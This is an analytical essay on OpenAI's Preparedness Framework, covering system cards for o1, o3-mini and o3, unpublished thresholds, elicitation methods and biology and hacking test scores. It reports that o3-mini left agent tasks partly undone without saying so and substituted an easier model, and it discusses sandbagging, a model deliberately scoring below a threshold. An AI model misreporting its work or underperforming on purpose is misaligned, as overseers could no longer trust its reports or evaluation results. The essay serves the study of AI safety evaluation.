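Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that this defeated the purpose of the card. OpenAI was supposed to check whether o1 had dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but on the day o1 came out it published results for a substantially weaker model under o1's name. Mowshowitz also asked whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version. He sent OpenAI a draft on December 11 and had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13.

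Mowshowitz's title overstates the problem. OpenAI had written in the December 5 card that its Preparedness tests used a "near-final" o1, although that was easy to miss. On December 19, OpenAI added a section listing which version it had used for which tests. It had used the released model to test refusals and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Mowshowitz had assumed otherwise, and had also assumed that METR tested the final o1, when it had an earlier checkpoint. But the objection is correct about the Preparedness tests, which determined the ratings.

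OpenAI argued that the results still applied because the near-final and released versions shared the same base model, and the later training had brought only incremental improvements in following formats and instructions. But OpenAI had also written that o1-preview scored higher than o1 on hacking largely because it followed instructions better. If poor instruction-following had held o1's scores down, fixing it should raise them.

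Some evidence suggests that it did. In January, OpenAI listed o1 at 48% on the software problems, up from 40.9% in December, and noted that its comparison scores for live models came from their latest versions. Some of that gain may come from an update that OpenAI released on December 17, which the o1 card does not cover. o1-preview's score on the same test had also risen between its near-final and final versions.

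Someone asked roon why OpenAI didn't test the current model and revise the card. Roon replied that progress was so fast that staff had to write more of these cards, and that the Preparedness tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to showcase ability.

The distinction is reasonable, because a company that wants to advertise a model needs its best score, while a company that wants to certify it as safe only needs to know that the best score would be low enough. Suppose a company has announced that any model scoring under 40 lacks the dangerous ability, and that finishing the training usually adds about 10 points. If the checkpoint scores 15, the company doesn't need to repeat the test, but if the checkpoint scores 35, the company has to test the final version. OpenAI published neither a cut-off nor an estimate of the gain, so readers can't tell which case o1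 resembled.

OpenAI described its Preparedness results as a lower bound on risk, because further elicitation or longer use could bring out more ability. Mowshowitz replied that judging a model safe requires an upper bound. A low score can serve as an upper bound only if elicitation was thorough, and testing a weaker version of the model undermines that. METR did not consider its own o1 result a good upper bound. The checkpoint it tested performed about as well as people with two hours per task, but METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, such as mistakes in using the tools.

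Mowshowitz did not think that OpenAI had released a high-risk model by mistake. He would have been surprised by a high rating in another category, but not by a medium one. He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a high-risk model medium.

The complaint came up again when the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's shortened safety testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relates that a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, and that OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had promised to specially train models for misuse to find the worst case, but had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI said its approach followed best practices and it documented its methods openly.

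OpenAI was clearer about versions in the o3-mini card. It listed two checkpoints at the start and stated that it had tested the launched model on everything except outside red teaming and two persuasion studies with human raters. A further exception, concerning the score behind o3-mini's autonomy rating, appears much later in the card.

### Persuasion and the comparison with people

OpenAI defined its persuasion ratings by comparison with people. Its main test used ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI had its models write replies to existing posts, and human graders scored these and earlier human replies from 1 to 5. The test had none of the political or personal stakes of a real campaign. The result was a percentile, the chance that a random model reply was rated more persuasive than a random human reply.

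o1, o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o all scored between roughly 80% and 90%. OpenAI concluded that o1 had "human-level persuasion capabilities" and wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones. On this measure, though, a model that was exactly as persuasive as the average person on the forum would score 50%. GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored 50.2% in September. OpenAI seems to have counted anything from average up to just short of the best writers as human level, which makes medium a very wide category.

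OpenAI said it did not rate o1 high because the model did not outperform top human writers. It defined "clear superhuman performance" as a score above the 95th percentile, the closest the December card comes to a published cut-off. But OpenAI did not say that 96% would have produced a high rating, or report what top writers would score on the test. Because graders disagree and a five-point scale is coarse, even an excellent writer would sometimes lose to an ordinary one. If the best writers scored 88%, o1 might already have been as persuasive as they were.

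Other evidence suggests that o1 was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. People who compared short political messages preferred those from o1 without safety training to those from GPT-4o 47.1% of the time. In January, OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o 53.3% of the time.

OpenAI also ran a game in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of GPT-4o, which starts with $100. o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations, and o3-mini without safety training got one in 79%, though it extracted only 9% of the money available. The persuasion rating stayed at medium. OpenAI labeled the game "contextual", its term for tests that do not inform risk levels, so even a score of 100% would not have counted toward a high rating. Excluding the game is defensible, because fooling GPT-4o is different from fooling a person. By April 2025 OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework, so the question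 no longer mattered for the ratings.

### A coding score raises the autonomy rating

On January 31, 2025, o3-mini became the first model that OpenAI rated medium for model autonomy. OpenAI credited better coding and research engineering, and in particular the model's performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which a model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI reported three scores:

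| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Agentless, a public program for testing models without their own coding tools | 48% |
| o3-mini, launch candidate | Agentless | 39% |
| o3-mini, a slightly different non-final version | OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging files | 61% |

With the same setup, o3-mini did worse than o1, which OpenAI had rated low. OpenAI's internal tools raised o3-mini's score by letting it edit files and correct its mistakes while it worked. OpenAI was right to count the higher score, because users would eventually give the model similar tools. But it didn't report a score for o1 with its internal tools, having explained in December that o1 did not support code execution or file editing. OpenAI may have rated o1 low partly because it could not yet measure what o1 would do with better tools. Either rating permitted release, so the mistake, if it was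 one, had no consequences at the time.

OpenAI kept o3-mini below high because the model did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, an ability OpenAI considered necessary for self-improvement. On a new test that asked models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own employees, o3-mini scored 0%, the lowest of any model tested. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini had misunderstood the test's interface, because it kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist, even after repeated correction. If so, the score is weak evidence of how well the model can do the work.

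The other results are more convincing. o3-mini's medal rate in data-science competitions was more than 10 percentage points lower than o1-preview's. No model could consistently complete the longer agent tasks, such as setting up another AI model on a server. The automatic grader sometimes passed o3-mini on these tasks, but when OpenAI's staff read the passing attempts, they found that the model had left major parts undone without saying so. In some attempts it had substituted an easier model for the one the task required. This is good evidence against a high rating, because the staff saw how the model failed as well as how often.

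OpenAI does not appear to have published in advance any score that would have changed the autonomy rating. It again mentioned indicator thresholds without giving their values. OpenAI rated o1 low in December after it scored 40.9% on the software problems, and rated o3-mini medium in January after it scored 61%. If the line between low and medium was on this test, it was somewhere in that 20-point gap. For the line between medium and high, readers have a score of 0% and no indication of whether 10% or 60% would have crossed it.

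One sentence about biology in the o3-mini card may contain such a threshold. OpenAI wrote that, on four of the five parts of its long-form questions, o3-mini without safety training achieved "either 2x GPT-4o pass rate or >20% pass rate". That wording fits a rule set beforehand better than it fits a result, although OpenAI did not call it a rule. If it was one, it probably marked the medium level. OpenAI reported that models were already close to the test's ceiling, and it gave no similar figure for a high rating.

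## The framework rewritten in April 2025 and its unpublished thresholds

On April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI replaced the beta framework with Version 2, which kept the High and Critical ratings and dropped Low and Medium. In the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that the dropped levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is accurate, since the two levels had always had the same consequences.

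The old ratings did show readers that OpenAI's models were improving, though, as when it rated GPT-4o low in biology and o1-preview medium five weeks later. Under Version 2, both models would have been below High. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz regretted losing the lower levels because they formed a scale. On that scale, with 4 as critical, Mowshowitz had placed GPT-4 Turbo at about 1.7 for CBRN and 2.1 for cybersecurity.

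The other changes that affect ratings are below.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories OpenAI rates | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| What the rating describes | The model before safeguards, and again after them | The model's ability without safeguards |
| Where OpenAI records the results | Scorecard | Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group |
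| Condition for release | A rating of medium or below after safeguards | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Under the beta, a model could bring its rating down to medium by refusing the test questions. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, but users can get around them with jailbreaks. Under Version 2, a High model stays High whatever protections OpenAI adds, and a separate Safeguards Report covers the protections.

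OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not qualify and now handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. Stein-Perlman agreed, but Mowshowitz thought this was a serious mistake, because people whom an AI has persuaded may no longer want to undo the harm.

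### The new biology threshold

A model now reaches High in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. This improves on the beta because the baseline no longer shifts as AI becomes an ordinary research tool. If OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, small gains could add up to a dangerous ability without any one of them counting as meaningful.

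OpenAI also removed one route to a high rating. Under the beta, a model was rated high if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In Version 2, only a "highly dangerous" new threat counts, and enabling one makes the model Critical. The 34 scenarios that Signature Science's experts rated for o1 were about designing new threats, so the same exercise would now be relevant mainly to the Critical threshold. The change log does not mention the removal. Mowshowitz, who thought the new biology definitions made more sense, warned readers not to treat the log as a complete list of changes.

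The framework still does not quantify "meaningful." Stein-Perlman pointed out that the definition does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices. At the lower figure, a model would enable 100 out of a million people with some biology training to make a weapon. That is alarming, but a trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Testers therefore can't work out from the definition alone how large an effect to look for.

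### How OpenAI reaches a rating

Version 2 applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to some internal systems and major updates. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. It uses the model's strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
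2. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them, and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group.
3. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive is a slower investigation, such as a laboratory study with human participants or testing by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation.
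5. As under the beta, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

An indicative threshold is similar to a rule-out criterion but less strict. The advisory group "may conclude" that a model below the thresholds is not High, but nobody has to conclude that a model above them is High. OpenAI wrote that the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

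In the earlier invented example, the company treated a score under 40 as showing that a model lacked the dangerous ability. If 40 were an indicative threshold, the group could clear the model that scored 15 without further work. For the model that scored 75, Version 2 would let the group rate it High, commission a study, or decide from the other evidence that the model was not High.

OpenAI later had to make such a judgment about the Critical level in August 2026, when it combined test results with expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. After running more tests, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1. OpenAI acted on its doubt before it had a firm finding, which is how a rule-out test is supposed to work.

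### Pass marks without numbers

OpenAI published no indicative thresholds in Version 2. The document's example of a biology evaluation lists topics, such as troubleshooting laboratory processes, and refers readers to earlier system cards for details. Those cards contain scores and some expert baselines, but no pass marks for biology.

In Version 2, OpenAI committed to disclosing the scope of its testing for major releases, its evaluations in each category, its "reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other decisive context. It may redact or summarize this information to protect safety or intellectual property. The commitment does not list thresholds. If the advisory group cleared a model because its scores fell below certain numbers, those numbers are surely part of the reasoning. But OpenAI could keep the promise without publishing them, by describing the tests and stating that the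 model did not reach High.

OpenAI promised in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), to keep publishing its findings as it had for o1, o3-mini and other models. Stein-Perlman took this to mean that OpenAI would share about as much as before, and considered that inadequate. The Capabilities Report is also less public than the scorecard it replaced. The 2023 template at least had blanks for limits such as "<X%". The new report goes to an internal group, employees may request a summary, and OpenAI promises the public only information about the results.

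Whether o3-mini's January 2025 scores would have crossed a threshold depends on where the unpublished thresholds lie. The model scored between the median expert and the experts' consensus on Gryphon's troubleshooting test, and below both on the written version of ProtocolQA. If the threshold on each test were the median expert's score, o3-mini would have crossed only the one on Gryphon's test. If it were the consensus score, o3-mini would have crossed neither, and the advisory group could have cleared it without further study.

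OpenAI also didn't explain what happens when a model crosses some thresholds but not others. To see why this matters, suppose there are five tests like the one in the earlier example. A dangerous model crosses each threshold 95% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time. For simplicity, suppose the five results are independent.

- If crossing any one threshold triggers a closer look, OpenAI catches practically every dangerous model, but it also investigates 92% of harmless ones (1 − 0.6⁵).
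- If a model has to cross all five, OpenAI investigates only 1% of harmless models (0.4⁵), but it misses 23% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.95⁵).

Real test results are correlated, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller. It would still be large enough that readers given the five thresholds would also need the rule for combining them.

OpenAI wrote that it wants evaluations with high recall (the share of dangerous models that a test flags) and high precision (the share of flagged models that are dangerous). The single test in the earlier example had a recall of 95% but a precision of only about 21%, because many harmless models also pass an easy test. A good rule-out evaluation will often look like this. High precision needs harder and more realistic tests, such as the studies that OpenAI reserves for deep dives. OpenAI published no estimate of either measure, so readers can't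 tell whether crossing a threshold is strong evidence of danger or only a reason to investigate.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

In Version 2, OpenAI again described its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It said it accounts for this uncertainty but did not explain how.

Stein-Perlman objected, as Mowshowitz had over o1, that the tests are supposed to give an upper bound, and added that a company can get one by including a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation or better tests. If the threshold is 40 and the buffer is 10, a model that scores 35 is not safely below the threshold, because its potential score is 45. o1-preview's score on ProtocolQA rose by about eight points between its near-final and final versions, so a 10-point buffer isn't excessive.

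OpenAI may have built such a margin into its thresholds already. They are supposed to signal that a model "may" have reached a dangerous level, which suggests they are set somewhat below that level. Outsiders can't check this either. Stein-Perlman also noted that Version 2 hardly mentions forecasting, whereas in the beta OpenAI had suggested it would predict when a model would reach a threshold and prepare beforehand. Under Version 2, OpenAI is still supposed to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

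Stein-Perlman also made a practical argument for buffers. OpenAI has rushed its tests in the past to avoid delaying a release. If it isn't going to delay, Stein-Perlman would rather it test earlier and leave a margin than squeeze every test into the last few days.

Another way to find an upper bound is to fine-tune a model, or train it further, for the misuse being tested. OpenAI promised in 2023 to do this, but *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, found little sign of it. A reader who helped start work on such tests in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the tests would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. The colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually.

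According to The Decoder, the o3-mini card mentions only that GPT-4o could solve a specific biological task after fine-tuning and gives no such result for newer models. Helpful-only models don't fill this gap, because training a model not to refuse makes it easier to measure what the model knows, while training it on weapons-related tasks could make it more capable.

Version 2 makes a narrower commitment. OpenAI now aims to match what a likely attacker could get out of the model with the access they would have. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it plans to release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and retrain the model. Adler, quoted in Fortune (2025), accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was more measured in CyberScoop. There, Adler wrote that people can reasonably disagree about whether these tests are necessary, and that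 dropping a promise is better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it, but that OpenAI should have been clearer that it had backed off. The change log describes the new policy as providing "more detail" on elicitation, which doesn't tell readers that OpenAI had withdrawn anything.

OpenAI's new rule is defensible because someone who can only type questions to a model can't retrain it, so testing a specially trained version would overstate what that person could do. The argument is weaker if someone could steal the weights or if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model. OpenAI counts enabling fine-tuning as a change that can require a new assessment. Even when no user could retrain the model, a fine-tuned version's score would give the advisory group an estimate of the buffer that Stein-Perlman wanted.

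OpenAI did carry out such tests four months later, when it released an open-weight model called gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web, while the cybersecurity training used hacking challenges. METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The exercise shows that OpenAI could do this kind of testing, and it fits the narrower commitment exactly.

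### What the text guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the framework obliges OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee to do. They used a method from affordance theory, the study of what objects make possible for the people who use them, to classify each clause by how strongly it steers someone's behavior. In their terms, a clause can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. Only "demand" and "refuse" are binding.

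They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories. They reached three conclusions:

- OpenAI's framework requests testing for a small minority of risks and demands it for none.
- It encourages the release of models with medium capabilities, such as o1.
- It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if a competitor has already done so.

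The third conclusion matters most for ratings. The chief executive appoints the advisory group's members and chair, provides the resources for testing, and can still overrule or bypass the group. So even if OpenAI published every threshold and the group applied them strictly, leadership could release a model against the group's advice.

The first conclusion is weaker. Coggins and colleagues found no demands partly because the framework is, in their words, "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of any voluntary policy, so on this point their method can't distinguish a strict policy from a loose one. Their tables also leave out the firmest sentences in Version 2. OpenAI wrote that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, and that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. Leadership could override these commitments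 too, but they are stronger than requests.

The second conclusion is a complaint about how much risk OpenAI accepts, since the beta also permitted the release of models rated medium. Coggins and colleagues also wrote that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee, citing the 2024 announcement of its original members, but he had left the committee in September 2024. They acknowledged other limits, including that they studied only OpenAI's framework and so could not show whether it was looser than its rivals' frameworks.

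Mowshowitz reached a similar view of leadership's power from the text alone, calling Version 2 a "trust us" document but crediting OpenAI with being open about this. Stein-Perlman similarly called the new wording on outside audits weaker but more honest. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, but according to Stein-Perlman it ignored that promise. Under Version 2, OpenAI will seek outside evaluation if it decides that a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

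### Whether to publish the thresholds

If OpenAI published its thresholds, outsiders could check its ratings by comparing a model's test scores with the thresholds. Luca Righetti had to find expert scores for o1-preview's tests in other organizations' publications, and still couldn't tell whether the model had failed by OpenAI's own standard.

Publishing the thresholds would also show when OpenAI changed them. OpenAI wrote that it chooses indicative thresholds in advance, but outsiders cannot confirm that a threshold stayed the same after the results came in. OpenAI can also change the standard by changing the tests. It may have had good reasons for dropping Cloning Scenarios in December 2024, but readers could not tell whether the standard had become easier or harder to meet.

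OpenAI already accepts this principle for safeguards. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, Version 2 lets OpenAI relax its own, but only if it announces the change publicly. It could announce changes to its thresholds too. This has become more pressing, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again as its models approached the Critical levels. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was doing so because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. That is a sensible reason to revise a policy, and OpenAI had said in Version 2 that it expected to do so before any model became Critical. But unless OpenAI publishes the old thresholds, outsiders will not know how far the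 new version raises or lowers them.

There are reasonable arguments against publishing the thresholds. Models eventually get nearly everything right on a proxy test, as OpenAI's were close to doing on its long-form biology questions, and a threshold that every new model crosses is no longer informative. OpenAI would have to keep replacing its thresholds, and each replacement could look like an excuse. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI shouldn't lock in its tests, but wanted it to discuss the current ones, why it had chosen them and what they might miss.

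A fixed cut-off can also mislead. On a test of 33 questions with a threshold of 40%, a model with 13 correct answers falls below the line and a model with 14 falls above it, although their abilities are nearly the same. The score itself can also be wrong, as o3-mini's 0% on reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes may have been. A mechanical rule would count that as a clear failure, while an expert reading the transcripts would discount it. Judgment helps in such cases, but people can also use it to excuse a high score, and a company with a release date has more reason to look for flaws in a bad result than in a reassuring one.

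Gaming is a weaker objection to publishing the thresholds. A developer could stop improving its prompts once a model scored just under a threshold, but OpenAI knows its own thresholds, so keeping them from the public doesn't prevent this. Secrecy might help against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a model that had learned the threshold from its training data could aim just below it. OpenAI lists sandbagging as an area for research and proposes either finding a way around it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability, both of which would work with a public threshold.

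OpenAI has good reason to withhold the questions and answers from its biology tests, because some of those details are hazardous. But learning that the pass mark on a troubleshooting test is 60%, for example, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and OpenAI already publishes its models' scores on such tests.

Publishing the thresholds could lead a company to set them higher, to avoid bad headlines when a model crosses one. It can set an internal threshold cautiously because crossing it only means some extra testing. This is probably the best argument for secrecy, but it assumes that the internal thresholds are cautious, which critics want to check.

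Most of the other objections are to binding thresholds, and the ones in Version 2 aren't binding. OpenAI could publish an indicative threshold and still let the advisory group depart from it with an explanation. For example, it could report that a model scored 50 against a threshold of 40, but that in a subsequent laboratory trial, beginners with the model did no better than beginners without it. A critic might think the trial was too small, but would at least know which evidence the rating depended on.

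## The finding that o3 was below High, April to June 2025

In February 2025, while the old framework still applied, OpenAI published the *Deep research system card*. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that browses the web at length before it answers, and it ran on an early version of o3. The Safety Advisory Group rated it medium risk in all four categories. But OpenAI added a new warning that, according to several of its biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat, which would make them high risk. It expected models to cross that line in the near future.

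On April 16, the day after it adopted Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI released o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached High in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The new card repeated the February warning word for word (OpenAI, 2025). Version 2 had no level below High, so the warning's phrase "on the cusp" was now the only official indication of how close o3 had come to that level.

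OpenAI must have had some idea of where the High threshold was to call o3 close to it, but it did not name the "several" tests behind the warning or say how much better o3 would have had to do. It also stopped using its argument for o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, which was that the models could not help novices because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. In explaining the o3 finding, it wrote only that helping experts adds limited risk and that models were close to helping novices. It did not explain why it believed o3 could not yet help them.

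OpenAI had come closer to giving a reason in February, when it reported that a group of experts who had seen the test results and tried deep research thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. The experts were addressing the right question, but they had limited experience with the model, and a model that enabled one novice in ten would still not fully enable the average novice. OpenAI reported no similar consultation about o3.

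### Four biology tests and five human baselines

OpenAI used four written tests for the biology finding and ran them on the launch versions of the models and on helpful-only versions, some of which could browse the web. It showed the models' scores in charts, and in the text it mostly reported whether these were above or below a human score.

| Test | Human baseline | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
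| Long-form questions on five stages of making a biological threat | None | Helpful-only versions above 20% on every stage; launch versions refused all the operational planning steps |
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Average human: 40% | Above, like every other model tested |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions with written answers | Median expert: 42% | Below, except for helpful-only o3 with browsing |
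| ProtocolQA, 108 questions with written answers | Expert consensus: 54% | Below |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th percentile of experts: 63% | Above |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Expert consensus: 80% | Below |

OpenAI wrote that the long-form test was "reaching saturation" and that the helpful-only models seemed able to put together information on all five stages, so the test could provide little evidence that o3 was below High. The 20% figure may also have been a threshold, since OpenAI had used it for o3-mini in January and deep research in February. If so, o3 had passed it on every stage, and OpenAI didn't say what followed from that.

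On the virology test, the 40% baseline was too low to distinguish between models. GPT-4o also beat it, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low risk in biology in August 2024, so OpenAI can't have treated a score above 40% as a sign that a model was High. OpenAI gave no higher baseline and didn't say who the humans behind the 40% figure were. Stein-Perlman's *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports a more informative outside result, that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

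ProtocolQA had been OpenAI's best evidence that its models would not help beginners. In December 2024, its models scored about half of the 42% scored by the median expert, a scientist with a doctorate and laboratory experience. Deep research reached 28% in February 2025, and helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% in April. The test has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question, and this version of o3 did as well as the median expert.

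o3's 43% on ProtocolQA was probably too high. OpenAI had built the test from published questions, and it warned that a model could benefit from online discussion of them. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the card for a later product that carries out tasks on the web, reported that o3's score had fallen after the company removed more of this contamination, and that no model had beaten the median expert. It did not give the size of the drop. In April, though, the advisory group presumably had the 43% figure, and OpenAI still described its models as "on the cusp", as it had when the best score was 28%. Either the phrase covers a wide range of scores or ProtocolQA was not among the tests behind the warning.

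The tests had also changed since February. OpenAI dropped BioLP-bench, on which o3-mini and all later models had beaten the human baseline of 38.4%. It also dropped the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, on which deep research with browsing had scored 90%. OpenAI had good grounds for both decisions, because both tests were public and it considered them contaminated. But dropping BioLP-bench removed the only laboratory-protocol test on which the models were clearly ahead of the human baseline, and OpenAI did not mention the change in the o3 card.

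### What Stein-Perlman wanted explained

In May 2025, Stein-Perlman opened AI Safety Claims Analysis, a website that compares what AI companies claim about their models' dangerous abilities with the test results they publish. Stein-Perlman described it then as about the only analysis of its kind. On June 9, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) summarized the findings and reported that OpenAI had not said how it concluded that its models were on the cusp, what results would change its mind, or how it thought test scores translated into help for a novice.

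Stein-Perlman also criticized other AI companies, writing that Google DeepMind had published results on six multiple-choice biology tests with no human comparison, and that Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

However, Anthropic had been clearer than OpenAI in a couple of places. It wrote that a model without the skills needed for one type of hacking challenge was unlikely to help experts meaningfully, so failing those challenges was good evidence of safety. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it also announced that models had become too good at a biology test for the test to rule anything out. Because Anthropic had disclosed this, Stein-Perlman was able to notice the inconsistency when it didn't repeat the point for its next models and simply reported that they were below the threshold.

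Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed "the expert human baseline" on the three OpenAI biology tests that had human baselines. Stein-Perlman concluded that the results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous biological abilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. The May version had made a stronger claim, that the models were apparently more capable than human experts.

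Whether the claim is true depends on the baseline:

- **Virology:** True for the only baseline OpenAI gave, although OpenAI called it an average human baseline, not an expert one.
- **Tacit knowledge:** True compared with the 80th percentile of experts. The models did worse than the experts' consensus.
- **ProtocolQA:** True for one version of o3, compared with the median expert, until OpenAI corrected the score in July. Every version did worse than the consensus.

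OpenAI compared its models with both typical experts and the experts' consensus, but did not say which comparison decided the finding. If it had set its thresholds at the level of a typical expert, o3 would have crossed two of the three and, on the scores available in April, narrowly crossed the third. If it had set them at the experts' consensus, o3 would have crossed neither of the two that have a consensus baseline.

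Stein-Perlman was right to look at the version of o3 with the best score, at least by OpenAI's own rules. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework calls for testing a model at its most capable, which for o3 meant the helpful-only version with browsing. OpenAI wrote that all models "except" this one fell below the median expert, which makes the most important result look like a minor exception.

Stein-Perlman's more cautious claim, that the tests did not rule out a High rating, is therefore justified, because o3 didn't clearly fail any of them on the evidence OpenAI had in April. The other claim, that the results suggest o3 did have dangerous abilities, is weaker, because a harmless model can also do well on tests that are easier than the real task. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that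 about half of OpenAI's biology evaluations were question-and-answer benchmarks, and that their implications for real risk were uncertain.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a more specific reason for caution. Benchmarks don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model, or apply it over a long, complicated project. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short. The paper's own trial found no significant benefit from models of about o3's generation, so OpenAI may well have been right that o3 was below High. But OpenAI had no such trial in April and did not make this argument in the card.

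Noosphere89, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, defended strict thresholds on similar grounds. Current tests don't require a model to remember much over a long task or to keep learning as it goes, and Noosphere89 thought this explained much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. On this view, a company could reasonably require near-perfect scores before worrying. Others could apply that requirement only if the company published it.

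### Close to a line, measured from below

OpenAI again described its scores as a lower bound on what the model could do. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that o3 was on the cusp. If a model's measured ability is just short of a threshold and the measurement is probably too low, the model may already be past it.

Browsing raised the launch version of o3 by 7 points on the Gryphon test but did nothing for o4-mini. If the unpublished threshold for High had been 5 points above o3's score without browsing, o3 would have crossed it only with browsing. OpenAI tested both conditions, so it caught this effect, but it did not say how much it allowed for effects it hadn't tested.

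*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing methods by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, found one such gap in OpenAI's testing of o3. OpenAI had tested helpful-only versions of the model but reported no extra training on biology or hacking tasks. This broke no rule, because under Version 2 OpenAI no longer promised that training for models it kept on its own servers.

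On June 18, nine days after Stein-Perlman's post, OpenAI published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which described the company's capability assessments as "informed by expert input" and designed to estimate when a model reaches High. OpenAI was also investing in laboratory studies of whether novices succeed at harmless substitute tasks. BGR, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's statement that o3 remained below the High threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, published in July, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had still not explained why it thought o3 didn't give novices meaningful help.

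### Hacking challenges and a missing pass mark

The same problem arose in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave its models more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. It sorted the challenges by the skill they require, ran each one 16 times, and reported how many a model would solve at least once in 12 attempts.

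| Model | High-school level | College level | Professional level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, no browsing (February) | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research, with browsing (February) | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| o4-mini, no browsing (April) | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3, no browsing (April) | 89% | 68% | 59% |

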